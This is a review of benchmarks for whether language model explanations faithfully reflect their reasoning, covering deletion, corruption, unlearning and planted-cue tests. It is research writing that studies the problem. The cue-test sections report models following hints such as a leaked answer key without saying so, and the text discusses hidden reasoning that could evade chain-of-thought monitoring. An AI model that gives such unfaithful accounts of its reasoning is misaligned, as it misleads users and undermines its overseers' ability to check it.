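# Benchmarks for the faithfulness of language model explanations: design and limits

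## Faithful explanations and what a benchmark can score

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers and users often want to know why a model gave a particular answer so that they can look for bias, fix an error or decide how far to rely on it. Some explanation techniques mark the words of the question that mattered most, and others have the model write out its reasons. Both kinds of explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may settle on an answer because of one detail in the prompt and then write a plausible justification that never mentions it. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer, and they have built a range of benchmarks (standard sets of cases with a scoring rule) to measure faithfulness.

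### Three forms of explanation

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of written explanations, and one of their examples can illustrate all three forms. A model reads two sentences. In the first, a white race dog wearing the number eight runs on a track. In the second, a white race dog runs around his yard. The model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label is "contradiction".

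A **highlight explanation** points to words in the input, here "track" and "yard". Many methods instead give every word a score, and the highest scores mark the words that supposedly mattered. Researchers usually get these scores by running a separate procedure on the model, such as removing each word in turn and recording how much the output changes.

A **free-text explanation** is a reason given in ordinary language after the answer, such as "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Unlike a highlight, it can include facts that neither sentence contains.

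A **chain of thought** is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. In the dog example, the model might write that the dog is on a race track and that race tracks are not normally in private yards, so the dog is not in his yard and the sentences contradict each other.

An explanation given after the answer and a chain of thought can contain exactly the same words and differ only in their order. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, write the output as *y* ⊕ *ε* for an explanation after the answer and *ε* ⊕ *y* for a chain of thought, where *y* is the answer, *ε* the explanation and ⊕ means "followed by". A model produces text one word at a time, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have caused it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but is not guaranteed to. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing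 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to make models more accurate, and that their use as explanations was a by-product.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work on natural language processing (NLP) had often run together. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. (In research on summarisation, "faithfulness" means that a summary agrees with its source text, which is a different property.)

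A model's explanation of how it did a sum can be plausible but unfaithful. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the internal computations of the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other computing its exact last digit, which combine to give 95. When asked how it got 95, however, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the computation the researchers found.

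Suppose the model had instead explained that the total is somewhere in the nineties and that numbers ending in 6 and 9 always add up to a number ending in 5, so the answer is 95. This explanation would be more faithful than the one it gave, although it sounds like a lucky estimate and a teacher would probably mark it down. Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation and may add artefacts, so the explanation is faithful only to the part that has been traced.

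Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge would be more likely to question an implausible explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness. People do not know how the model reached its answer (if they did, they would not need the explanation), so their ratings measure plausibility. Showing that explanations help users do better at a task does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words,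 and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are deliberately unfaithful.

A third property, correctness, applies to the answer. Suppose a model labels the dog sentences "follows from" because nearly every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The answer is wrong, but an explanation that reports the word overlap is faithful, and anyone trying to repair the model would want that explanation. Likewise, if the model relied on a false step in its reasoning, a chain of thought that includes the step is faithful in reporting it.

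In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often a chain of thought had one of the two properties without the other. They collected chains of thought from four models on four datasets, and two experts labelled each one faithful or unfaithful.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

An unfaithful chain of thought accompanied 23% of the 790 correct answers, and a faithful one accompanied 48% of the 393 wrong answers. (The paper's text reports that nearly 40% of cases were not both correct and faithful, but its own counts give 49%.) Experts assigned the labels by reading the text, so the exact proportions are only as reliable as their reading. Even so, wrong answers clearly came with unfaithful chains more often than correct answers did, though the association is far too weak to use accuracy as a proxy for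 faithfulness.

Comparisons between models need more care. Shen and colleagues report that, on a set of algebra problems, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1-8B (88.6% against 75.3%) and also more often unfaithful (26% against 22%). The dataset averages about 74 cases per model and task, so the four-point gap in unfaithfulness may amount to a difference of three chains of thought.

### The assumptions behind the tests

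Researchers who test faithfulness without seeing a model's reasoning process have to assume something about how that process relates to the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests then in use and found three such assumptions, mostly unstated.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Two tests follow from it. An explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions, and an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different predictions from the model's own. The second test requires an explanation that yields predictions, either because it is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, or because a person can read it and guess what the model will output.

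Addition provides a counterexample to the assumption. One program can add by carrying the 1, and another by combining the sum's rough size with its last digit. They give the same answer to every sum but work differently. A method that described each program accurately would give two different explanations, and would fail the first test because they differ.

The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore fails if its explanations differ for two nearly identical inputs that get the same output. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such a test is better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, since a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs. For current language models, it is also hard to judge which inputs are similar. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen,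 Muscato and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation can alter a model's output, and the output can vary between runs even when the input does not. Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person may therefore not count as similar inputs for the model.

The *linearity assumption* holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It justifies testing a highlight by deletion, where erasing the highest-scoring words should change the decision and erasing the lowest-scoring words should not. The dog example violates the independence condition, since "track" counts towards a contradiction only because "yard" is in the other sentence. Sun makes the same point about word scores in fact-checking, where a name in the claim matters because it recurs in the evidence, and describes methods that score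 pairs of words or phrases for this reason. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves decline to endorse the assumption.

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that all three assumptions fail for language models that explain themselves, and that existing tests do not suit these models. Their opinion paper reports no experiments, and they conclude more than their argument requires. An assumption that holds roughly on some tasks can still support a useful test there, although failing one such test does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

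Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it loses information and will deviate from that process on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample to a method will therefore find one, and calling methods "not faithful" soon stops being informative. They propose instead to grade how faithful a method is on a given model and task, or on a given region of inputs, down to a single case. They leave open how to compute such a grade.

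### Two things called a benchmark

In this field, "benchmark" refers to two different tools, and readers can easily mistake the results of one for those of the other.

One kind of benchmark scores models or explanation methods. It assumes that a faithfulness metric is valid, applies it to many explanations and reports that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's. Zaman and Srivastava define a faithfulness metric as a function *F*(*x*, *y*, *ε*, *M*) that returns a number, where *x* is the input and *M* the model. This definition does not guarantee that the number measures faithfulness.

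The other kind of benchmark scores the metrics. It tests whether a metric can distinguish explanations already labeled faithful from those labeled unfaithful. This is called *meta-evaluation*, and it is difficult for explanation methods in general, a problem that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) named in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. A single paper can do both. Shen and colleagues report how often each model's chains of thought are unfaithful, and they also use their labels to grade eleven methods of detecting unfaithfulness.

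Meta-evaluation became necessary because faithfulness has no ready answer key. Unlike an arithmetic benchmark, which compares the model's output with the right sum, a faithfulness benchmark would have to compare the explanation with the model's internal reasoning, which Shen and colleagues call unobservable. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number it computes, but there is no full translation of those numbers into reasons that could be compared with a written explanation. Anthropic's tracing provides part of that translation, though in 2025 it took a few hours of human effort to make sense of one prompt of a few dozen words.

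So researchers measure a *proxy*, an observable property that should accompany faithfulness, such as whether the answer changes when they delete a highlighted word. Sun notes that the proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results vary with the task and the model. When two metrics disagree about an explanation, only cases with known labels can settle the matter, because a third metric would be another proxy. The labels come either from experts who read the explanations or from researchers who construct cases with the true reason fixed in advance. A mistaken label will make a good metric look bad.

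### Reading the scores

Meta-evaluations report a few statistics, which the ten invented cases below illustrate. A detector gives each explanation a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flags it as unfaithful if the score is above 0.5.

| Case | True label | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unfaithful | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | unfaithful | 0.90 | yes |
| 3 | faithful | 0.80 | yes |
| 4 | unfaithful | 0.70 | yes |
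| 5 | faithful | 0.60 | yes |
| 6 | faithful | 0.45 | no |
| 7 | faithful | 0.40 | no |
| 8 | unfaithful | 0.30 | no |
| 9 | faithful | 0.20 | no |
| 10 | faithful | 0.10 | no |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are unfaithful, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of unfaithful cases that the detector flags, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. *F1*, which is high only when both precision and recall are high, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67 here.

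The F1 that a detector can get without examining any cases depends on the share that are unfaithful. If four of ten cases are unfaithful, a detector that flags all ten has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. An F1 of 0.5 may therefore be good on one dataset and worthless on another. In Shen and colleagues' results, the F1 of a random classifier ranges from 0.10 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the model.

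*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. The detector agrees with the label in 7 cases out of 10. It flags half of all cases, and 4 in 10 of all cases are unfaithful, so flagging at random at the same rate would agree with the label half the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5). Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The detector that flags everything also gets 0. Researchers use the same statistic to report how well two human labellers agree.

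All of these depend on the cut-off, but *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful case has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Four unfaithful and six faithful cases make 24 pairs. Cases 1 and 2 each score higher than all six faithful cases, case 4 scores higher than five, and case 8 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 19 ÷ 24, or 0.79.

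Zaman and Srivastava use *diagnosticity*, a measure closely related to AUROC. They pair a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one for the same question and answer, and count how often the metric scores the faithful one higher. As with AUROC, guessing gives 0.5, if ties are rare. But diagnosticity gives no credit for a tie, while AUROC conventionally gives half, so a metric with only two possible scores may get a diagnosticity far below 0.5 even if it never scores the unfaithful explanation higher.

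## Deleting input words or reasoning steps

Many faithfulness metrics assume that if an explanation names what mattered for an answer, removing what it names should change the answer. Researchers test a highlight explanation by deleting the highlighted words and running the model again. They test a chain of thought by cutting it short, putting a mistake in it or replacing it with dots, and then asking for the answer again. These tests need no human judges, and most need only the model's outputs. They directly measure the importance of the words or reasoning steps, which is only a proxy for the explanation's faithfulness. A deletion can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

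### Two scores for a highlight

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. Comparing a model's highlights with these markings gives a measure of plausibility. For faithfulness, they used two scores that compare the model's confidence before and after a deletion:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

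sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Here *x* is the input, *r* is the set of highlighted words, and *m* is the probability that the model gives to the answer it originally chose. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without those words. It also has a sufficiency score near zero, because the model needs little else. (The name is confusing, since a low sufficiency score means that the highlight is sufficient.)

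Suppose a model reads "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" and classifies it as negative with a probability of 0.95. The table shows both scores for three possible highlights, using made-up probabilities.

| Highlight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rude | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| rude | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
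| soup, waiter | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

"Cold, rude" scores well on both measures, and "soup, waiter" scores badly on both. "Rude" is nearly sufficient by itself, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.06 because removing it leaves "cold", which is enough for a negative prediction. If the model used both words, highlighting only "rude" is correct but incomplete, but comprehensiveness would be just as low if the model had ignored "rude".

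For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also score words at random for comparison. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like the one about the dog, random scores had an average comprehensiveness of 0.08. Attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different words, scored only 0.11. Gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's numerical form, scored 0.18. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on many altered copies of the input, scored 0.44. On sufficiency, attention did worse than random (0.58 against 0.49).

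LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. This may be partly because it finds important words by altering the input and recording how the output changes, and the benchmark scores those words in much the same way.

### The off-distribution objection

Deleting "cold" and "rude" leaves "The soup was and the waiter was". People rarely write such sentences, so the model's training data will have contained few of them. The model's confidence may fall because the grammar is broken, whether or not it relied on the missing words. If deleting any two words lowered the probability to about 0.55, the comprehensiveness of 0.40 would not distinguish this highlight from any other pair of words.

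One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with parts removed, so that the removal alone should no longer cause errors. DeYoung and colleagues contrast their scores with ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues (2019) that retrains the model for each fraction of the input removed. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and it produces a different model, which may have learned to use words that the original did not. A fall in the new model's accuracy therefore shows that the deleted words carried information about the right answer, but not that the original model used it.

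Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raised the off-distribution problem for highlight explanations in particular. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, respond to this objection without changing the model. They compare each highlight with random highlights of the same size, assuming that unnatural text will harm both about equally.

The procedure keeps the top-scoring 20% of words, called the highlight, and measures how much of the prediction score remains without the rest. In the paper's example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty input scores 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the highlight retains (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. The procedure repeats the measurement with 50 random selections of words. If the highlight retains more of the signal than 46 of them, its *win rate*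 is 92%, compared with 50% by chance.

Basu and Chakraborty also calculate a *p*-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance. The formula adds one to the number of random selections that did as well or better and divides by 51, which gives 5 ÷ 51, or about 0.10. By the usual standard of 0.05, a win rate of 92% on a single sentence is weak evidence. The win rates they report are much stronger evidence because they use up to 500 examples from each dataset.

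They criticise ERASER for having no random baselines, which is not quite right. DeYoung and colleagues published results for random scores alongside the others, but did not test the difference statistically.

### How much the kind of deletion matters

A random baseline removes the average effect of damaged text, but some highlights may benefit from the damage more than others. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeat every test with a second way of removing words, which they call an operator. It replaces the words outside the highlight with stretches of text from other examples instead of deleting them, after filtering out words that would give away the label. The input keeps its length and looks more like ordinary writing, though it may contain misleading signals.

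They tested seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. These are some of their win rates for highlights based on attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, short film reviews | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

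For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the same highlights appear highly faithful when words are deleted but less faithful than random highlights when words are replaced. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness depends on how the input is altered and that researchers should report results for more than one method.

The 44-point gap is exceptional, however. Deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and short-text task, and the median difference was 1.7 points. The mean was 4.6 points, or 2.7 without the Llama 3.2 result. The two operators' win rates fall on opposite sides of 50% in only two of the 21 combinations. On long reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review does more damage than deleting 80% of a sentence. The choice of operator can therefore reverse a conclusion, but in most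 of these cases it moved the score by a few points.

A third operator, replacing words with a mask symbol, had a much larger effect. On short film reviews with GPT-2, attention highlights had a win rate of 60% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted words and 13% when they masked them. They rejected masking for this type of model because it led to degenerate outputs. That choice is sensible, but it shows how much the results depend on deciding in advance which damaged inputs a model can handle.

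Basu and Chakraborty also report that 18 of 56 English combinations did worse than random under deletion, a result they call "anti-faithful". Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. But half of the 18 were within five points of chance, and only two were below 40%, the cutoff for "anti-faithful" in their chart's colour key.

They argue that agreement between operators suggests a result is trustworthy, and support this with cases whose outcome they consider known. In four film reviews, gradients had highlighted a word such as "a" instead of the adjectives, and the highlights had a win rate of 0% under both operators. But the only independent reason to call these highlights unfaithful is that "a" seems an absurd basis for judging a film, which is a judgement of plausibility. Their examples of faithful highlights have no independent label. Agreement makes it less likely that one kind of damage produced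 the score, but it cannot confirm that the score measures faithfulness.

### Four ways to corrupt a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the deletion idea to written reasoning. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, using four corruptions designed to detect different faults.

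| Corruption | What the researchers do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the chain after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same |
| Added mistake | Put a mistake into one sentence, then let the model rewrite everything after it | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrase | Reword the opening, then let the model continue | Accuracy falls |
| Filler tokens | Replace the whole chain with strings of dots | Accuracy rises above its level with no chain |

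The early answering and added mistakes tests check for *post-hoc reasoning*, which the model writes after its conclusion is settled. One question asks what share of all Huhulians own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and picked 7.2%. The written steps clearly affected this answer, because when the researchers changed 24% to 20% in them, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

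The paraphrase test is designed to detect information hidden in the choice of words, and the filler test to detect useful computation that the model does while producing text but does not write down. The results showed neither, since accuracy was about the same after paraphrasing and did not improve with dots. On two tasks the dots slightly lowered accuracy. Lanham and colleagues suggest that such strings may be unlike anything in the training data, which is another case of the off-distribution problem.

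The reasoning affected answers much more on some tasks than on others. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A larger effect on answers did not always mean a larger gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the reasoning had the second-largest effect but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

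Lanham and colleagues also measured how often reasoning before answering changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They describe this as less faithful reasoning in larger models. A simpler description is that the larger model could answer more questions without written reasoning. Results on addition problems fit this, since answers changed less often when the sums were easier or the model was larger.

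The researchers designed each test to rule out one way that reasoning can be unfaithful. They caution that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

Later researchers used the tests to judge individual explanations. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) counts the later steps of a chain as unfaithful if replacing them with filler leaves the answer unchanged. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies a similar rule to whole chains, replacing each with a single "..." and classing it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Lanham and colleagues had used the filler test for a different purpose, which was to check whether dots could improve accuracy as much as reasoning does.

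### Where the answer stands in the text

Chains of thought often end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." A model that has to answer after reading the chain can copy the number. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with written solutions, to test how much this affects corruption studies.

Garcia divided each solution into three parts and corrupted one part at a time by swapping operations such as plus and minus and adding one to the numbers. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, answered 97% of problems correctly when given the intact solution and 6% when given only the question. Corrupting the first or middle part made almost no difference, but corrupting the last part cut accuracy to 21%. This would usually be taken to mean that the last steps were the ones that mattered.

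Garcia then removed only the sentence stating the answer. Accuracy was 96%, and corrupting the last part of the solution lowered it to 92%. The drop shrank from 76 points to 4, which the paper calls a 19-fold reduction.

The ratio is calculated correctly, but it is less exact than it looks. Garcia describes the comparison as using 300 matched problems, while the paper's tables list 100 problems for the 76-point drop. The *p*-value of 0.022 quoted with the claim tests only whether the remaining four-point drop differs from zero. Because the denominator is only about four points, a change of one or two points in it would change the ratio a lot. Still, the fall from 76 points to about 4 is far too large for sampling error to explain.

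In a second experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the stated answer separately. Each figure is the percentage of 300 problems that Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly in that condition.

| | Correct answer stated | Wrong answer stated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the reasoning had little effect when the chain still ended with the right answer. An added-mistake test that left the final sentence in place would therefore classify nearly all of these chains as unfaithful, even if the model had needed every step to first reach the answer.

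Models do appear to need the steps at that stage. Garcia had the same model write its own solutions and interrupted it after each step to ask for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. So for the same model on the same kind of problem, the reasoning seems to matter a great deal when the chain is cut short but hardly at all when it is corrupted in place.

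The tendency to copy was weaker in the larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, two models of 7 billion parameters copied the wrong answer in 98% and 100% of cases, Phi-4 (14 billion) in 30% and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. The rate also depended on the format. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied the wrong answer every time in one version of the test, 59% of the time in another, and only 2% of the time when the wrong answer was in a header above the question. The confound may be small for frontier models, which Garcia did not test, but it is a serious concern for the many studies in this field that use small open models.

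This problem affects Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test more than their added-mistake test. Garcia describes the method as their protocol but corrupts steps in place, whereas Lanham and colleagues let the model rewrite everything after the mistake, including the final answer. Their added-mistake test therefore leaves no old answer to copy. In the early-answering test, cutting the last sentence often removes the stated answer. Lanham and colleagues knew that their chains almost always end with the answer, so they did not paraphrase whole chains.

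Garcia recommends that researchers running corruption studies check whether the model can answer from the question alone, report where the reasoning chain states the answer, and corrupt each part of the chain in turn. If the chains end with a sentence stating the answer, Garcia also recommends repeating the test without that sentence.

### Unlearning a step

Another way to stop a model copying from the chain is to hide the chain when the model answers. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, do this in a method they call FUR. They change the model itself, because deleting a fact from the text does not delete it from the model, which may still know the fact and use it. Their tool is *unlearning*, further training that makes a model less likely to produce particular text. The procedure has five steps:

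1. Ask the model for its answer directly, and again after a chain of thought. Keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the chain into sentences.
3. For each sentence separately, train a copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less likely. Only one set of weights in each layer changes, a set that earlier research had linked to stored facts.
4. Ask each altered copy for its answer directly, without a chain.
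5. Call the chain faithful if at least one copy gives a different answer.

A second version of the score measures how much the original answer's probability drops when the model unlearns each sentence, so the steps can be ranked by that drop.

The method works only if the training removes the intended information and little else, so Tutek and colleagues checked this in three ways. The probability of the targeted sentence fell by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. Answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same 95% to 99% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by no more than 0.3 points.

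Across four models and four datasets, FUR classed between 22% and 71% of reasoning chains as faithful. An added-mistake test gave a lower share in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, and Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests which alter only the text may underestimate faithfulness. They may be right, but there were no ground-truth labels to check either test against, so a higher share doesn't show that FUR is more accurate.

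Some of the changed answers may also be accidental. If unlearning a sentence changes 2% of answers to unrelated questions, a chain of five sentences has about a 10% chance of at least one accidental change (1 − 0.98⁵), assuming that the changes are independent. At 5% the chance is 23%. These estimates are rough, partly because some of the "unrelated" questions depended on the same facts, particularly in the sports dataset. Accidental changes at these rates could explain a good part of the lowest results, but not the highest. Tutek and colleagues also found that the more thoroughly a sentence was unlearned, the more often answers changed (a correlation of 0.94). They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, but stronger training also alters the model more, so some increase would be likely anyway.

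If no answer changes, the FUR result is inconclusive. The reasoning chain may have been unfaithful, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had another valid route to the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their result as a lower bound on the share of faithful chains. It would be a mistake to use it to detect unfaithful ones.

FUR also covers only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, because a model whose answers differ may have used two different processes. This excludes the cases where the chain had the clearest effect on the answer, which early answering would count as strong evidence that the reasoning mattered. The FUR experiments use question-answering tasks that depend on facts because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. FUR also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to test most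 commercial models.

### Importance and faithfulness

Even a perfect deletion test would measure only whether the deleted word or reasoning step affected the answer. Two simple cases show how this can differ from whether the explanation is faithful.

In the first case, the model reports a step that it took but did not need. For example, when asked whether 30 is prime, it writes that 30 is divisible by 2 because it is even, and divisible by 5 because it ends in 0. Suppose the model did check both facts. Removing either step leaves the answer unchanged, because the other is enough. Removing both probably leaves it unchanged too, since most models can answer this question without written reasoning. FUR would find no effect if the model could still use one fact after unlearning the other. Both steps are true reports, but all these tests would score them as unimportant. The words "cold" and "rude"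 in the restaurant review cause the same problem for highlights.

In the second case, the model copies from a false step. A chain calculates that four boxes of six pencils contain 24 pencils, but ends with "The answer is 25." A small model given this chain answers 25, as in Garcia's experiment. The last sentence is extremely important, since changing its number changes the answer. But the chain presents the multiplication as the reason for the answer, when the multiplication had no part in it. Tutek and colleagues raise a similar objection to adding mistakes, since a model may follow the erroneous text instead of its own reasoning. The changed answer then shows that a chain can mislead the model, not that the original chain described how the model reached its answer.

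The same thing could happen without tampering. A model might choose option B because the user seems to prefer it, write an unrelated justification ending in "The answer is B", and copy that letter as its final answer. Changing the last line would change the answer, so the chain would pass a corruption test even though it never mentions the user's preference.

Defenders of these tests can reply that some uses of a chain of thought require it to affect the answer. Correcting a wrong step can improve the answer only if the answer depends on that step. Reading the reasoning to catch a harmful plan also requires the model to rely on what it writes, because a model that could reach the same result without writing out its reasoning could leave the plan out. Lanham and colleagues similarly argue that there is little reason to trust reasoning that had no effect on the answer.

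The reply is sound for these uses, but in the monitoring case it applies to the chain as a whole and does not justify failing a chain because one step was redundant. It also does not apply to free-text explanations written after the answer. Corrupting such an explanation cannot change the answer, so a corruption test would fail even a true account of how Claude added 36 and 59.

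## Planting a cue and checking whether the explanation mentions it

Corruption tests can miss a reason that the explanation omits, such as the user's preference for option B in the example above. Cue tests are designed to detect such omissions. Researchers add a cue favoring B to the prompt, see whether the model switches to B, and check whether its explanation mentions the cue. Papers often call the cue a hint.

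### How the test works

A typical test on a multiple-choice question has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the cued option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

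The score is the share of switched cases in which the explanation acknowledges the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. Chen and colleagues applied it in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their acknowledgement rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam and graduate-level science questions. Every cue pointed to a wrong option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, checked the chains of thought for an acknowledgement of the cue.

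| Cue | What the prompt claims | Switched cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Professor | An expert believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
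| Leaked key | Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

A sixth cue, which moved the target option to the top of the list, caused only 186 switches, and Young left it out of the comparison. Across the other five, the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of switched cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained little of the difference between models.

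DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. The higher score doesn't show that the model had become more faithful, because Young used more explicit cues, one of which told the model to use the leaked information. The model version and judging criteria may also have differed.

The rate of acknowledgement also depends on where researchers look for it. In a rougher keyword search, Young found a reference to the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the final answers may also have little room for it, since the prompt asks only for a choice of option. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually will not learn about the cue.

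### What counts as a mention

Suppose a chain of thought begins "The professor says C, but let me check" and then gives only chemical reasons for C. It mentions the cue but contains no statement that the cue affected the answer. Whether it passes depends on how the researchers define acknowledgement.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 switched cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4%. Adding a panel of three models to judge the cases that the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. (The paper's breakdown by type of cue implies about 82% for the phrase search, so its 74.4% is doubtful. The other two figures agree with their breakdowns.)

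For the professor cue, the search with the panel gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. In 883 cases, only the first method found an acknowledgement, while only Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 2 cases. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

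Young takes these results as evidence that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. They support the narrower conclusion that referring to a cue is different from giving it as a reason. Checking whether the text gives the cue as a reason is closer to measuring faithfulness, because a model can refer to a cue without acknowledging that it followed it.

### The effect of scoring only switched cases

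The third step of the test is well justified, because a faithful explanation need not mention a cue that had no effect. But the score then covers only the cases where the cue changed the model's answer, and the model's behavior can affect which cases those are.

Suppose a model sees cues on 100 questions and follows them on 30. It acknowledges the cue in 12 of the 30, which gives a score of 40%. A new version behaves the same way, except that it rejects the cue in 6 of those 12 cases. The score counts only cases where the model follows the cue, so it is now 6 out of 24, or 25%. Both versions follow the cue without acknowledging it on 18 questions, and the new one is harder to mislead, but it gets a lower faithfulness score.

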